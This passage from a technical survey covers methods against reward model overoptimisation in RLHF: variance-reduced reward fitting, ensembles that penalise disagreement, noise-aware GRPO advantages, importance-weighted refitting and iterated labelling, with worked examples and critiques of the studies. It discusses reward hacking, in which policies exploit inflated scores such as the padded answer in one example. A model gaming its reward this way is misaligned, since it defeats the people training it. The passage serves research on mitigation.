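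Here $\ell$ is the usual loss on a pair with recorded verdict $z$, and $\ell_\eta$ is the expected loss on a pair under the auxiliary model. The second term subtracts this expected loss on the labelled pair, and the third adds back its average over new pairs from the reference policy, which need no human labels. If the labelled answers came from that policy, the two terms cancel on average, even when the auxiliary model is poor.

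Suppose a reward model has one parameter, which measures how strongly people prefer the longer of two answers. People choose the longer answer 90% of the time in half of the pairs and 50% of the time in the other half. The reward model makes the same prediction for both kinds of pair, which would be 70% with unlimited data. With 100 comparisons, its prediction has a variance of 0.21/100. Labellers' individual choices contribute 0.17/100 of this, and the chance mix of pairs in the sample contributes 0.04/100.

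The method can remove the second part because the auxiliary model supplies the two percentages and the reference policy shows how common each kind of pair is. The standard error falls from 4.6 to 4.1 percentage points, but the prediction of 70% is still wrong by 20 points for both kinds. If people chose the longer answer 70% of the time in every pair, the reward model would be correct, the mix of pairs would not matter, and the method would not reduce the standard error. Ye and colleagues prove the same result in general.

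### How much true reward this saves

Let $R(\phi)$ be the true reward that a policy loses, compared with the best possible policy, by training on a reward model with parameters $\phi$. For parameters $\hat\phi$ fitted to $n$ comparisons, Ye and colleagues show that, apart from smaller terms,

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat\phi)]\approx R(\bar\phi)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi)\,\big(-\nabla^2J(\bar\phi)\big)\Big),$$

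where $\bar\phi$ is the fit to unlimited data and $J$ is the resulting policy's true reward. (Their theorem omits the factor of one half that appears in its proof.) Variance reduction shrinks the second term. The first comes from preferences that the reward model can't represent, and it stays the same. The saving also shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so it matters most when comparisons are scarce.

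The theorem assumes that the parameters fitting the comparisons best also lead to the highest true reward available with that reward model. Ye and colleagues call this assumption restrictive. It rules out much of what causes overoptimisation, namely errors on answers far from the labelled ones.

The experiments also depart from the theory, because Ye and colleagues approximate the average over new answers by sampling a pair for each prompt. In the example above, sampling one new pair per comparison would add back the whole 0.04/100, leaving the variance unchanged, while sampling ten would add back only 0.004/100. Any gains may therefore come partly from something other than lower variance, such as extra training on answers that the auxiliary model has judged.

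Only one experiment measured true reward. In it, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive ones. This test used the method in place of DPO, without a separate reward model. The method generally earned more true reward than DPO at the same KL distance. On conversations with an assistant, GPT-4o mini preferred the method's answers to DPO's about 80% of the time. On AlpacaEval, the method led the next best one by 2.9 points, but by only 0.8 after adjusting for length.

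Ye and colleagues also used the method to fit a separate reward model, then trained policies on it with PPO and GRPO. With GPT-4o mini again as the judge, these policies won 48–64% of comparisons under PPO and 52–77% under GRPO against policies trained on an ordinary reward model, depending on the sampling temperature. In one example, the judge praised the biology in an answer that said hummingbirds have "sorel muscles", which seem to be invented. The tests did not track quality during training, so they don't show whether the better-fitted reward model delays overoptimisation.

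### Discounting scores on which reward models disagree

Training several reward models with different random seeds exposes some of their chance errors as disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five at a time and compared three ways of combining their scores. The first takes the mean, the second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

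$$r(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose all five models score one answer 2, while four score another answer 1.5 and the fifth scores it 5. The second answer has the higher mean, 2.2. But its lowest score is 1.5, and with $\lambda=0.5$ its penalised score is 1.22, so both of the cautious rules choose the first answer.

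Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and flipped 25% of the labels in some experiments to imitate human disagreement. Under best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the average single model's by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Since $n$ determined the KL distance they reported, the gain did not come from stopping at a smaller distance.

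Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which limited the gold score. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with the disagreement penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards answers that some of the models scored too highly.

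When all the models share an error, the penalty for disagreement is zero and the lowest score is as inflated as the mean, so the cautious rules do no better than averaging. Coste and colleagues' models were especially likely to share errors, because they started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed, though neither kind of ensemble removed the shared errors.

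### Predicting the noise in each score

An ensemble multiplies the computation needed to score each answer. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train one reward model to predict a range of ratings for each answer. They use the median of the predicted distribution as the score. They calibrate the range on held-out ratings so that it contains the actual rating about 90% of the time, then convert its width into a noise variance $\tau_i^2$.

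Where GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation $s$, Pan and colleagues first subtract the average noise variance from $s^2$ to estimate how much of the spread is real:

$$s_{\mathrm{real}}^2=\max\Big(0,\ s^2-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tau_j^2\Big)+\zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{s_{\mathrm{real}}^2}{s_{\mathrm{real}}^2+\tau_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_{\mathrm{real}}}.$$

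When the rewards for all answers in a group are equally noisy, this equals GRPO's advantage times $s_{\mathrm{real}}/s$. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, a prompt whose answers' true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4 keeps 99% of its update. A prompt whose answers are all equally good gets almost no update, whereas GRPO would give it a full-sized one. Pan and colleagues write that their formula reduces to GRPO in this case, but they leave out the factor $s_{\mathrm{real}}/s$.

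The method does less to correct a single inflated score. In the paper's illustration, someone asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the mean of the group's four scores is 9. GRPO gives the padded answer an advantage of 1.66 and the good one −0.15. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the other three, the method lowers the padded answer's advantage to 0.40, but it also lowers the good answer's, to −0.22. The method still subtracts the ordinary mean, which the inflated score has raised, so training continues to make the good answer less likely.

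The conversion from width to variance also looks wrong. It uses the full width of the range as the standard deviation, but for normal errors the standard deviation is half the width, so the noise variance comes out four times too large.

The abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments only test how well the reward model predicts ratings. On the half of the test answers where its predictions were most certain, its scores explained 54.3%, 79.4% and 98.5% of the variance in ratings on three datasets. The best competing methods reached 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5%. Pan and colleagues leave policy training to future work and warn that the predicted ranges may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the calibration data.

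### Reweighting old comparisons

Discounting uncertain scores makes a policy more cautious, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate on the policy's new answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a way to do that without new labels. Every so often, it refits the reward model to the original comparisons, multiplying each pair's loss by

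$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The reward model's loss gives more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy is likely to write. On average, this weighted loss equals the loss on comparisons of the current policy's own answers.

The price is higher variance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the refitted model's loss on the current policy's answers exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

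$$4W\,\mathfrak R_N+WC\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $W$ the largest weight and $C$ the largest possible loss on a pair. $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how easily the reward model can fit random labels, and typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. Weights ten times as large then require 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. If each token in two 500-token answers becomes 1% more likely, the weight is already about 21,000.

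In a small simulation with two-dimensional actions, refitting the reward model twice with full weights brought the policy close to the best possible reward, while ordinary PPO stalled. For language models, the paper reduces the variance by capping the weights and raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become $10^{40}$ times less likely then still has 91% of its original weight, so the refitted model trains on nearly the same loss as before.

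The method nevertheless produced clear gains. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred a policy's answer to the reference answer. The first row averages three runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Task and policy | Standard training | With two refits |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia, 1 billion | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
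| Summaries, Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia, 1 billion | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from resetting the reference policy in the KL penalty, which the method also does at each refit. In a separate single run with the smallest Pythia model, PPO reached 59.6%. Resetting the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. The comparison did not include refitting with equal weights, which could also help if the new reward model makes different chance errors and the policy can no longer exploit the old ones.

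### Collecting new comparisons

Labelling the current policy's answers avoids extreme weights but costs more. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this process with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. They trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labelled pairs, then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

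Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score turned negative beyond a KL distance of about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at large distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Average scores also hid part of the problem, since the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high KL distance in every round.

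Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, this gave the reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, which by the $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula would raise the achievable gain by only about 10%. Reward models trained on just the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than in the first round, so the choice of answers to compare mattered as well as the number of comparisons. The study did not test a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers, which would show how much collecting in rounds adds for the same number of comparisons. The first round was also a weak starting point, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

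When the reward models were small, combining those from different rounds worked less well than pooling the data. But with 160-million-parameter reward models, taking the mean or the lowest of their scores came close to pooling by the fourth round.

Restarting the policy from its original parameters in every round gave the best results. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. New labels can make the reward model more accurate, but a policy that has lost most of its variety rarely samples the better answers that the new model would reward.
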